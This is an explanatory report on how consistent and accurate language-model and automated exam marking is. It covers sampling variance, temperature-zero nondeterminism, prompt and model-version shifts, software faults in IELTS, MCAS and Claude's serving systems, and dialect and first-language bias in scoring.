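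Models seem most consistent when each decision is a simple yes or no. In Frohn's study, models decided whether a pupil had met each of two or three criteria. Agreement between runs, corrected for chance, was 0.89 to 0.97, even at temperature 1.

Essay-style answers leave more room for marks to vary. In an informal test from 2026, described in *Bias Bytes Special Edition*, Hedlund answered a 52-mark GCSE history paper, scanned her answers and had three models mark them 100 times each.

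| Model | Average mark | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.9 | 22 | 31 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.0 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.2 | 20 | 28 | 8 |

Claude's lowest mark was on the edge of grade 3 and its highest was in grade 7, by grade boundaries that Hedlund adapted from those for the whole GCSE. The variation seemed to come from the essay-style questions rather than the recall questions.

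This is one script, written by an adult imitating a 16-year-old, so it cannot show how much marks vary on other scripts. The ranges also make the marks look more variable than they typically are, because a range grows with the number of runs. If marks follow a bell curve, the range of 100 marks is about five standard deviations, so the standard deviations here would be roughly 1.8, 2.8 and 1.6 marks.

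*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) reports a less favourable result. Four models marked 67 student essays three times, and consistency was measured with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every run puts the essays in the same order. For the total mark, it was 0.42 for Claude 3.5, 0.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13 for DeepSeek V2. Three random orders would give about 0.33 on average, so the first two figures are only slightly above chance. DeepSeek's is below it, which suggests that something other than inconsistency lowered the figure. Kendall's W also falls when a model gives many essays the same mark, unless the researchers correct for ties, so the low figures may partly reflect marks that hardly differed between essays.

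Re-marking also captures only part of the uncertainty in a result. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that questions students about programs they have written and marks their answers. When it marked the same transcripts again, the scores usually agreed closely, but in six cases they varied by 6 to 12 points because a half-point change on one answer moved the student's average into a different band of the score table. When students took two such exams on different pieces of work, their scores correlated at only 0.31. Some of the difference between a student's two scores is real, since a student may understand one program better than another.

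### Candidates near the pass mark

Suppose a candidate's marks over many runs would average 2 marks above the pass mark, with a standard deviation of 2 and a bell-shaped distribution. A single run fails the candidate if its mark is more than one standard deviation below the average, which happens about 16 per cent of the time.

*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a formula in which two marks for the same work differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × the standard deviation in 95 per cent of cases. Here that is 5.5 marks, so putting a script through the system twice could change the candidate's mark by a large amount without anyone having made a mistake.

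If the runs are independent, averaging n of them divides the standard deviation of the mark by √n. With four runs, it falls from 2 marks to 1. The pass mark is then two standard deviations below the candidate's average, so the risk of failing drops to about 2 per cent.

Averaging doesn't correct an error that every run shares. If this candidate deserves to pass by 2 marks but the model marks the work 3 marks too low, the runs average 1 mark below the pass mark. Averaging more runs then makes it more likely that the candidate wrongly fails.

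| Runs averaged | Chance of failing if the model is right on average | Chance of failing if it marks 3 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 69% |
| 4 | 2% | 84% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 93% |

Averaging also helps little when the runs already agree. Frohn took a majority vote over as many as seven runs, and kappa with the human markers rose by no more than 0.02. Seven runs cost about seven times as much as one. Frohn reports that Xue and colleagues found that voting over five runs of the same model improved its agreement with human markers by less than 1 per cent. Combining five different models worked better, although agreement was still modest.

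### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the software no longer draws words at random, but the same request can produce different text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to how servers group requests.

A model produces each word by adding and multiplying very many numbers, and a computer keeps only a limited number of digits in each result. If it keeps three, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

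A busy server handles many users' requests together as a batch. To keep its processors fully occupied, it may split long sums differently for small and large batches. This changes the order of addition, which can change how the results are rounded. The probabilities the model calculates when marking a candidate's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Unlike the serving faults that affected Anthropic's Claude in 2025, this happens when the system is working normally.

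The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. They would not change the mark for the puddle answer, because 0.55 is well above 0.42, but they could if the two probabilities were 0.4801 and 0.4799. Once one word differs, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the reply may change too.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A model that writes a page of reasons before giving a mark has hundreds of chances to diverge in this way, compared with only a few for a model that outputs just the mark.

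These counts measure how often the wording changed, not how often a mark would change. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o scored the same interviews five times at temperature 0, and agreement between runs was 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

The remedy is to make the computer add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant software to do this, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate speed test, a standard server handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the fixed-order version took 42 seconds after some work to speed it up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work. An exam board that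 sends scripts to a commercial service has to rely on the provider to adopt the fix.

### Changes to the instructions

The model's instructions are part of the text it continues, so rewording them changes the probabilities of the marks. The order of the criteria can matter too. If the model marks grammar first and argument second, the grammar mark is already in the text when it predicts the mark for argument, and a low first mark may lower the second. Example answers give the model a standard to mark against, which is why they shifted the models' essay marks in the Durham study.

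*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, by Kucia and colleagues, measured how the instructions affected the marks given to almost 40,000 essays. One version of the instructions gave only what to mark and the scale. The other added the mark scheme's full description of each level. Both used a temperature of 0. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with human markers.

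| What the model marked | Kappa and average error with names only | Kappa and average error with full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark, from 1 to 6 | 0.53, 0.39 too low | 0.60, 0.05 too low |
| Three separate marks, from 1 to 5 | 0.41, 0.19 too low | 0.39, 0.34 too low |
| Six separate marks, from 1 to 5 | 0.32, 0.66 too low | 0.24, 0.83 too low |

With the fuller instructions, the model's overall mark matched the human one exactly for 47 per cent of those essays, up from 17 per cent. But they made the model harsher and less accurate when it had to give several marks at once. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of many criteria may interfere with one another. An exam board that split one overall mark into six and kept its detailed instructions could therefore make the marking worse.

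This was a large change to the instructions, and the study didn't test smaller ones, such as replacing a word or swapping two criteria. It also used open models and no example answers. In a smaller study by Morjaria and colleagues, which AlGhamdi summarises, ChatGPT-4 marked 60 short answers by medical students. It gave about 0.4 points more than the human markers on a five-point scale when it had no mark scheme for the particular question, but the difference disappeared when it had one.

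A board can't assume that rewording the prompt will have the effect it wants, as Estonian researchers found when they told GPT-4.1 to be less lenient.

### A new version of the model

When a provider trains a new version of a model, the numbers inside it change, which may change its standard of marking. The change is easy to miss if the product's name stays the same, as it did when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. If a school buys a marking tool, the tool may pass scripts to another company's model, and the tool's maker can switch models without the school noticing.

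The Estonian study shows how far marking standards can differ between versions of a model. On grade 9 essays marked out of 27, Karjus and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave an average of 0.46 marks more than the examiners, while the later GPT-4.1 gave 1.71 more. An exam board that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have raised the average by 1.25 marks without any improvement in the essays. The averages of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed by about 2.5 marks, though they belong to different product lines.

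Even the smaller shift could change many results. If the old version's marks follow a bell curve with an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, and the pass mark is 14, then 31 per cent of candidates fail. Raising every mark by 1.25 reduces that to 21 per cent. Candidates who took the exam a year earlier could fairly complain that it had become easier to pass.

Two models can rank answers similarly but accept different numbers of them as correct, so comparing their rankings would not reveal the problem. Zhao and Li found a correlation of 0.90 between the marks of DeepSeek and Qianwen. But when a score of at least 3 out of 4 counted as correct, DeepSeek accepted 71 per cent of the officially correct answers and Qianwen only 50 per cent. If a board replaced DeepSeek with Qianwen and kept the same pass mark, many good answers would start to fail.

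A board may have no choice about changing models. Karjus and colleagues used dated versions, such as GPT-4.1-2025-04-14, which prevent unannounced updates. But a provider can retire a dated version that runs on its servers, and the board then has to move to another model, perhaps in the middle of a series of exams that it intends to mark to one standard.

A board can detect such a shift by keeping a set of answers with agreed human marks and having the model mark them again before each exam. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS also call for continued comparison with human marks once a system is in use, and they list consistency among the concerns particular to marking with generative AI (*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2025).

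### What a board can keep fixed

Setting the temperature to 0, where the provider allows it, stops the model from picking words at random, and using a dated version keeps the model the same until that version is retired. An exam board can also give the model the same instructions for every candidate, but a different wording might have been just as reasonable and produced different marks. The board could find out how much the marks depend on the wording by marking a few hundred old scripts with several versions of the instructions.

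A board that runs an open model on its own computers has the most control. It can keep the model for years and use it again if a candidate appeals. It still needs software that adds numbers in a fixed order, because in the usual programs the order can vary with load, even on private machines. It should also keep the same chips and software, since a change in either can alter the arithmetic.

To have this control, the board has to buy and run powerful computers, and the best models may not be available to it. Karjus and colleagues used commercial models partly because few open ones were good enough at Estonian, but they thought a locally monitored system with a controlled model would probably be better for real exams.

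A model can mark consistently and still be wrong. In AlGhamdi's study, Claude's marks hardly changed after a week, but on another set of papers from the same exam they averaged 0.68 points out of 20 above the lecturer's. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) gives a clearer example from medical training. When judging whether a student's questions suggested specific causes for a patient's symptoms, the models agreed closely with one another but not with the human markers. AlGhamdi reports that Xue and colleagues found no link between how consistent a model was and how accurately it marked.

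Perfect repeatability can hide useful information. At temperature 0, the puddle answer gets one mark every time, so nobody sees that two marks were almost as likely. If examiners would have accepted "goes quicker", every candidate who wrote that sentence loses a mark. At temperature 1, repeated runs would split between one mark and two, and the board would know to have an examiner read the answer.

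## Software faults in the marking system around the model

An exam board can keep the model, the temperature and the instructions unchanged and still issue wrong results, because the model is only one part of the marking system. Other programs collect the answers, pass them to the marker, add up the marks and work out the grades. Faults in these programs can cause wrong results whatever kind of marker the board uses.

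### From the answer to the certificate

Suppose the candidate who wrote about the drying puddle took the exam on a computer. The test program saves the typed answer (in a paper exam, somebody scans the page). The board's system sends the answer, the question and the mark scheme to the marker, which returns a mark. Another program adds up the marks and uses the grade boundaries to convert the total into a grade. The board then releases the result to the candidate and anyone else who needs it, such as a university. The table gives an invented fault for each step.

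| Step | Example of a fault | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | An operator files one candidate's scanned pages under another's number | Candidates get marks for somebody else's work |
| Transfer to the marker | The software cuts off every answer after 2,000 characters | Candidates who wrote the most lose marks, however accurate the marker is |
| Marking | A server fault makes the model choose unlikely words | Some marks are wrong, and a second run may give different ones |
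| Transfer back | The system records a missing mark as 0 | A candidate loses every mark for that question |
| Conversion to a grade | The program uses last year's boundaries | Many candidates near a boundary get the wrong grade |
| Release | The board sends out results before checking them | Schools and universities act on wrong results |

Several of these faults have occurred in exams that did not use a language model. In Tennessee in 2016–17, the testing company Questar failed to update its scanning software. *Thousands of Tests Scored Incorrectly in Tennessee* (Gewertz, 2017) reports that 9,400 of 600,000 tests got wrong scores and that about 1,700 of the errors affected whether a student counted as proficient. A state spokeswoman said the errors did not affect statewide results, which means nobody could have spotted the fault from those results.

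India's Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) had teachers mark scanned Class 12 papers on screen for the first time in 2026. *Wrong totals, blur scans, web glitches* (Hindustan Times) reports that the board processed 9,866,622 answer books and had to mark 13,583 by hand because repeated scans were illegible. NDTV (2026) reported around 20 cases of a scan belonging to another candidate. Students discovered these errors themselves after asking to see their marked papers. One of them, Vedant Shrivastava, gained nine marks in physics, according to the board's account in the Deccan Chronicle. *CBSE OSM Evaluation Row* (Shukla, 2026) reports that he disputes the board's explanation.

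Financial Express' *CBSE re-evaluation row* (2026) reports that students had applied to see about 856,000 answer books by 23 May. If the rest contained mix-ups at the same rate, there would be about 230 in total. That is only a rough guess, because students with a surprising mark had more reason to apply.

CBSE (2026) had told the public that on-screen marking "eliminates totalling, posting and uploading errors". Teachers no longer need to add up marks, but some students claimed that the marks on their pages did not match their totals. In January, a trial at five Delhi schools had identified at least 36 problems, including weak protection against data loss, and the board announced the full rollout 19 days after receiving the report (Hindustan Times' *‘Blind checking’, series of technical issues*).

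Faults in converting marks can be easier to see because they change many results at once. In 1999 a statistician at Tennessee's education department noticed that two-thirds of the state's scores on the TerraNova test had fallen. The testing company eventually found a programming error in the percentile rankings (Education Week, 2003).

A wrong result is harder to correct once it has been released. Mississippi's education department found that a contractor had misscored most of the preliminary results sent to school districts in spring 2024. Our Tupelo (2024) reports that some students ended up meeting the graduation requirements and graduated in the summer.

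### IELTS, 2023 to 2025: rule-based marking

Universities, employers and immigration authorities use IELTS to judge people's English. Examiners mark the writing and speaking components. For listening and reading, a rule-based program compares the answers with keys set by subject experts. One platform holds the test content and sends the candidate's responses and the answer keys to the marking program. The program returns the marks, and the platform calculates the results.

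Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) describes two faults in this exchange from August 2023 to September 2025. Both affected on-screen questions in which candidates fill gaps in sentences. The first put the answer keys in the wrong order on their way to the marking program. Ofqual has not published the questions, but an invented example shows the effect.

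| Gap | Correct word | Word in the misordered key | Candidate A's answer | Candidate B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | forest | river | forest |
| 2 | forest | river | forest | river |
| 3 | coast | coast | coast | coast |
| Mark deserved | | | 3 | 1 |
| Mark given | | | 1 | 3 |

When the answer key contains a mistake, any candidate who answers that question correctly loses marks, and a candidate gains marks only by making the same mistake. Far more results are therefore likely to be too low than too high.

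The second fault involved diacritics, which are marks such as accents and umlauts that some languages add to letters. IELTS policy is to ignore them, but in some circumstances the program gave 0 to a correct answer that contained one.

Cambridge English, which develops and marks the test, processed 7,786,614 tests in the period and found wrong marks in 93,865 of them, or 1.2 per cent. The total appears to include tests taken on paper, which the faults could not affect, so the rate among on-screen tests was probably higher. The wrong marks changed the result in 63,216 cases and made no difference to it in the other 30,649. In all, 62,794 people had received a wrong band for listening or reading. IELTS told candidates that over 99 per cent of tests were unaffected, which is correct for results but not for marks.

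The overall band was wrong for 21,717 of these people, too low for 20,602 and too high for 1,115. IELTS averages the four component bands and rounds to the nearest half band. A half-band error in one component moves the average by 0.125, which is enough to change the overall band about one time in four. The actual share was about a third, probably because some components were wrong by more than half a band. One Vietnamese candidate, whose reading band was adjusted from 7.0 to 8.5, had doubted the original score but assumed that the scoring system could not be wrong (Tieu Bac and Trong Nhan, 2025, *IELTS adjusts scores for multiple test-takers in Vietnam*).

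Many institutions set a minimum for each component, so a wrong reading band could matter even when the overall band was right.

### Why it lasted two years

The errors began on 24 August 2023, according to The PIE News' *Ofqual fines Cambridge English £875k over IELTS marking errors* (2026). Cambridge English noticed them only in September 2025, when it installed a fix to its error monitoring. Some of the affected candidates had paid to retake one component or have their results checked, but these requests had not led the company to the fault. Most candidates who receive a band half a point too low cannot tell whether the cause is a marking error or a bad day.

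An independent audit traced the causes to a modernisation programme that began in June 2019. Cambridge English accepted that it had introduced changes without properly working out what the software needed to do, documenting its design or testing it. It had also provided too few resources.

The regulator, Ofqual, had seen related weaknesses before. In Ofqual's *CAE Undertaking* (2020), the company, then called Cambridge Assessment English, promised improvements after an audit and a review of incidents that included marking-key errors and incorrect results. Ofqual closed that case in December 2022, less than nine months before the new errors started. The company had shown that it had kept its promises, but this evidently did not guarantee that later software changes would be safe.

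### Correcting the results

On 26 September 2025 Cambridge English told Ofqual that it would raise every result that was too low but lower inflated results only where leaving them alone would do more harm than good. There is a reasonable case for this, since the candidates had done nothing wrong and some had probably made plans based on their results. But a hospital or university that requires a certain band needs it to mean the same for everyone. Ofqual replied that an exam body should normally correct all affected results, and Cambridge English agreed on 22 October after also consulting immigration authorities, universities and licensing bodies.

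Ofqual's position seems right, but it was harsher on candidates because the emails didn't go out until November and December 2025, more than two years after the first faulty tests.

Everyone whose result changed could have a refund or a free resit. Cambridge English paid refunds to 26,246 people, and 1,145 took a resit. It received 270 complaints and upheld 24. Nineteen of the complaints concerned missed opportunities, and it upheld two of these and paid compensation. Many of the Vietnamese candidates who had received the emails said the corrections were of little use, since most had already applied to universities with their old scores.

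Cambridge English also identified four people whose visa eligibility had depended on a wrong result, all of whom had since resat the test and met the requirement. Ofqual found no evidence of serious harm from other organisations' reliance on the results, but acknowledged that nobody could fully verify the extent of that reliance. A rejected applicant may never have known that their band was wrong.

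In June 2026 Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000, about £14 for each person with a wrong result. The fine would have been higher if the company had contested the case. Correction, compensation and support cost the company more than £6 million. It has also undertaken to report to Ofqual on its improvements until October 2027 (Ofqual, 2026), although the regulator will not publish the action plan.

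### Who lost marks for accents

A Spanish speaker may absent-mindedly type "región" for "region", and a French speaker may type "hôtel". An Indonesian speaker is less likely to do this, because Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet almost without accents. If the program gave such answers 0, it would have penalised some language groups more than others for something the test was not meant to measure.

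It is unknown whether this happened on a noticeable scale. Ofqual counts the two faults together, so its figures do not show how many of the 93,865 tests were wrong because of accents, or which languages those candidates spoke. Its notice also describes the affected questions as ones in which candidates choose words from a list, which would give them no chance to add an accent. Yet the same notice says the accent problem arose in answers candidates had to enter themselves. The accent fault may have affected only a small share of the tests.

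Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by language. One looks feasible, because IELTS regularly publishes scores by first language and nationality. Cambridge English could count the candidates in each group who lost a mark for an accent and divide by the number who took the affected questions.

Texas routinely checks for a similar weakness in rule-based marking. Some questions in its state tests ask pupils to type a number, a word or a short phrase, and each year experts review answers that do not fit the original rules. For example, they may decide to accept "ferst" for "first". In September 2026 such a review gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). Nine schools and five school districts also received better official ratings. The state's automated scoring engine had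 not marked any of these answers. A similar review of the IELTS answers that scored 0 might have found the accented ones much sooner.

A language model would probably read "región" as "region", so it would be less prone to the accent fault, but it would have no such protection against a misordered key. In the Durham physics experiments, models given a false solution deducted marks from entirely correct answers.

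### Massachusetts, 2025: a trained scoring engine

In July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, compared pupils' essays with their preliminary scores in the state's MCAS tests and thought something was wrong. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent for the city's schools, looked at three essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, but she gave it 6.

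The state then had its testing contractor, Cognia, investigate. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Cognia had the affected essays rescored, and officials rechecked the spread of scores in randomly chosen batches. The state said it had resolved the problem by early August, before families normally get their full reports.

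*Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, describes a trained scoring engine that works alongside human markers. In grades 3 to 8, the engine gives the first score and people mark 10 per cent of the essays as a check. This check apparently did not reveal the fault before the teacher did. The system sends essays the engine cannot score to a person.

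Massachusetts had tested automated marking carefully. In 2018 it used an engine to rescore close to 400,000 responses after people had marked them and the state had reported the results (Massachusetts DESE, 2019). An earlier pilot on one essay question had shown very high agreement between automated scores and those of expert markers. Such trials can show how well an engine scores the essays it receives, but not whether every essay will reach it intact in a live exam years later.

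The state has described the cause only as a temporary "technical issue". Neither it nor Cognia appears to have disclosed which part of the system failed, why it affected these 1,400 essays or whether most of the wrong scores were too low. The engine may have scored the essays incorrectly, or it may have received only part of the text. It may also have given the third essay a good score that another program lost and replaced with 0. The smaller scoring errors on the other two essays fit the first two explanations better.

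Answers can get stuck on a pupil's device before they reach a marker. Cognia's *Appendix B MCAS Student Kiosk Error Message Guidance for Technology Staff* (2025) explains how a school can export responses from a Chromebook, save them as a file and contact the service centre so that the responses count. Nothing links this problem to the 1,400 essays, but it shows how many steps a typed answer may have to go through.

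The state said the error affected an average of one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts would be nearly ten per district. Perhaps the average was per school, or one of the numbers is wrong.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that human markers might need to check more than a tenth of the essays, which would help with any of these faults. She also expected AI scoring to become more accurate with time, but that would help only if the engine had received the text and scored it wrongly.

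An unusual number of zeros can be a sign of lost answers, but it may have other causes. Texas also uses a trained scoring engine, and critics complained about a spike in zeros on writing questions in the first round of tests it marked, in late 2023. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that officials pointed to other causes, including the large number of students retaking the exam.

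### Claude, August and September 2025: a language model

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access to it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs the model. These faults made some of Claude's replies worse, although the model itself had not changed. There is no indication that an exam board was using Claude to mark live papers at the time, but the faults could have affected any use of it.

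The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. This initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how the system distributed work among its servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the servers meant for long texts. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August.

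The share was much lower for the same model on other services, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Two exam boards using Sonnet 4 through different services in the same week could therefore have had very different risks.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and code might contain obvious errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic has not said what share of requests it affected.

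The other fault was in the step where the software finds the most probable candidates for the next token. In December 2024 Anthropic found that the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature 0, because parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and gave different results for which token it was. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

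In marking, this could change a mark that was not in doubt. Suppose the model gives the puddle answer one mark with a probability of 0.97 and two marks with a probability of 0.02. At temperature 0, the candidate should always get one mark. If the software drops the one-mark option, two marks becomes the most probable option left, and the candidate gets two.

Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but gives no percentage for it either.

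### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month. On 12 September, Anthropic was still adding an affected model to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

Before releasing a change widely, the company runs standard sets of test questions, has engineers try the model and gives the new version to a small group. The problems got through these checks, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It can still reach the right conclusion after writing one odd word in a long answer. A marking model that writes only a number has no chance to recover, so the same fault might affect its marks more than it affects the test results.

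The test results were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to see. Different faults affected different models and services at different times, so the complaints looked contradictory. The third bug was especially hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read.

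Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run tests continuously on the systems that customers use. Continuous testing is important for marking because a fault can begin after an exam board has checked the model. A board that checked Sonnet 4 on old scripts on 4 August would have found none of these problems, since the first began the next day.

### Half the candidates on faulty servers

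A server fault is particularly unfair when it affects only some of the candidates. Suppose 1,000 candidates' marks would normally follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 50. Half the scripts go to faulty servers, where each loses three marks. The three-mark loss is invented, because Anthropic did not measure how its faults affected marking. The table shows how many candidates fail. Some rows do not quite add up because of rounding.

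| | 500 on sound servers | 500 on faulty servers | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 79 | 79 | 159 |
| Fault, pass mark stays at 50 | 79 | 121 | 200 |
| Fault, board moves the pass mark so that 159 fail | 61 | 97 | 159 |

With a fixed pass mark, the fault fails 42 candidates who should have passed. The average falls by only 1.5 marks, which the board could easily put down to a slightly weaker year.

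Moving the pass mark hides the fault. If the board wants the usual proportion of candidates to fail, it lowers the pass mark to about 48.4, and the overall pass rate is exactly what it expected. The lower mark helps some candidates on the faulty servers, but 18 more of them still fail than should have, and 18 candidates on the sound servers pass who would otherwise have failed.

To find the fault, the board would have to compare the two groups of candidates. It would need a record of which server marked each script, which a customer of a commercial service may not have. Anthropic's account gives dates and models, so a board could work out when its marking was at risk but not which scripts were affected. It would probably have to re-mark every script from that period.

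The effect on candidates also depends on how the faults are distributed within each paper. Anthropic described its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If a paper has ten questions, the chance of a faulty server is 16 per cent and each affected answer loses one mark, the average loss is 1.6 marks whether the system chooses a server separately for each answer or sends all ten to the same one. With separate choices, 83 per cent of candidates lose something, but very few lose more than four marks. With a single server, 84 per cent lose nothing and the other 16 per cent lose ten marks each.

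### Similar faults in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published another account of this kind, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the problems came from three changes the company had made to the products built around the model, including Claude Code, its programming tool. The model and the servers were working properly, and customers who sent requests straight to the model through its programming interface were unaffected.

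On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users noticed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had made the trade-off deliberately but the effect was worse than it expected, so this was closer to a side effect than a malfunction.

A change on 26 March caused a malfunction. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step of that session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic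 took more than a week to find the cause.

In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no decline. Engineers later removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A marking tool that has the model give reasons before the mark could have the same problem if its maker shortened the reasons to save money.

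## Marking errors that fall unevenly on groups of candidates

Some marking errors depend on how a candidate writes, and people who share a first language, a dialect or a disability often write in similar ways. A language model can therefore be accurate on average and still mark the same group of candidates too low in every exam. A server fault, by contrast, harms whichever candidates' scripts happen to reach the faulty machine.

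### Errors that cancel out in the average

Researchers often check for this with the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average machine mark − average human mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

A positive figure means that the machine gives higher marks than the human markers. Dividing by the standard deviation allows comparison between exams marked on different scales.

In a hypothetical exam, 800 candidates write in their first language and 200 in a second language. Human markers give both groups normally distributed marks with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The pass mark is 50. The language model gives first-language writers one mark too many and second-language writers four too few.

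| | First-language writers | Second-language writers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Average human mark | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average machine mark | 61 | 56 | 60 |
| SMD | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Fail by human marks | 127 | 32 | 159 |
| Fail by machine marks | 109 | 55 | 163 |

One total is out by one because of rounding. The overall SMD is zero because 800 extra marks cancel 800 missing ones. The number of fails hardly changes, but 23 more second-language writers fail. The board would notice this only if it knew which candidates were in each group and calculated each group's SMD.

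A group's own standardised mean difference (SMD) can also hide errors. If the machine marks the group's best writers four marks too low and an equal number of its weakest writers four marks too high, the errors cancel out and the group's SMD is again zero.

### How the errors arise

A trained scoring engine learns from past human marks. If the examiners marked down non-native phrasing regardless of the quality of the argument, the engine will learn to do the same on every script.

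An engine can also learn from features that go with quality in most essays but not all. If poor spellers in the training essays also tended to argue badly, the engine may lower its mark for argument when the spelling is poor, so a dyslexic candidate with a strong argument would lose marks. In spoken exams, the software may turn speech into text before marking it. If it wrongly transcribes what a candidate who stammers says, it will mark words the candidate did not say.

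Such shortcuts can also favour a group. The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which ETS's e-rater, an older scoring engine, tended to give TOEFL candidates from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human markers did. Some of these candidates may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human markers easily recognised as off-topic.

Generative marking relies on text rather than examiners' marks for its training, and some kinds of English are much more common in that text than others. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared how models handle standard American English and African American English. The way models split text into tokens before reading it was not the main cause of the gap in their accuracy on reasoning questions. A spelling such as "buildin'" may become three tokens where "building" is one, but when Yang made nine models read letter by letter, the gap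 grew in five and shrank in four. The gap seems to come from training. A text in African American English and its standard version pushed a model's internal numbers in directions that differed more than those for two unrelated standard texts.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) measured how dialect affects models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers took questions the models had answered correctly in standard English and reworded them in Singaporean or African American English. On one general-knowledge test, accuracy on these questions fell by 7 to 20 percentage points. The models were older and mostly small, but Yang still found a gap with GPT-5.5.

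Further training on human preferences may add to the problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during this training. The models often scored the mainstream version of a text higher than the African American one, and they matched human preferences about 4 per cent less accurately on African American texts.

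None of these experiments involved marking, but a model that misreads a question in a dialect could well misread an answer in one. The problem is likely to be worse in languages with little text for a model to learn from. The Estonian researchers found few open models that were good enough at Estonian. A board that offers the same exam in English and another language would have to check the marking in both, because a model that marks well in English may not do so in the other language.

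### First languages in TOEFL essays

The most detailed recent evidence concerns candidates' first languages. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 language model to score essays, using 480 marked TOEFL essays. He then had it score 12,100 others from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. For these essays, ETS has published only whether the human score was low, medium or high.

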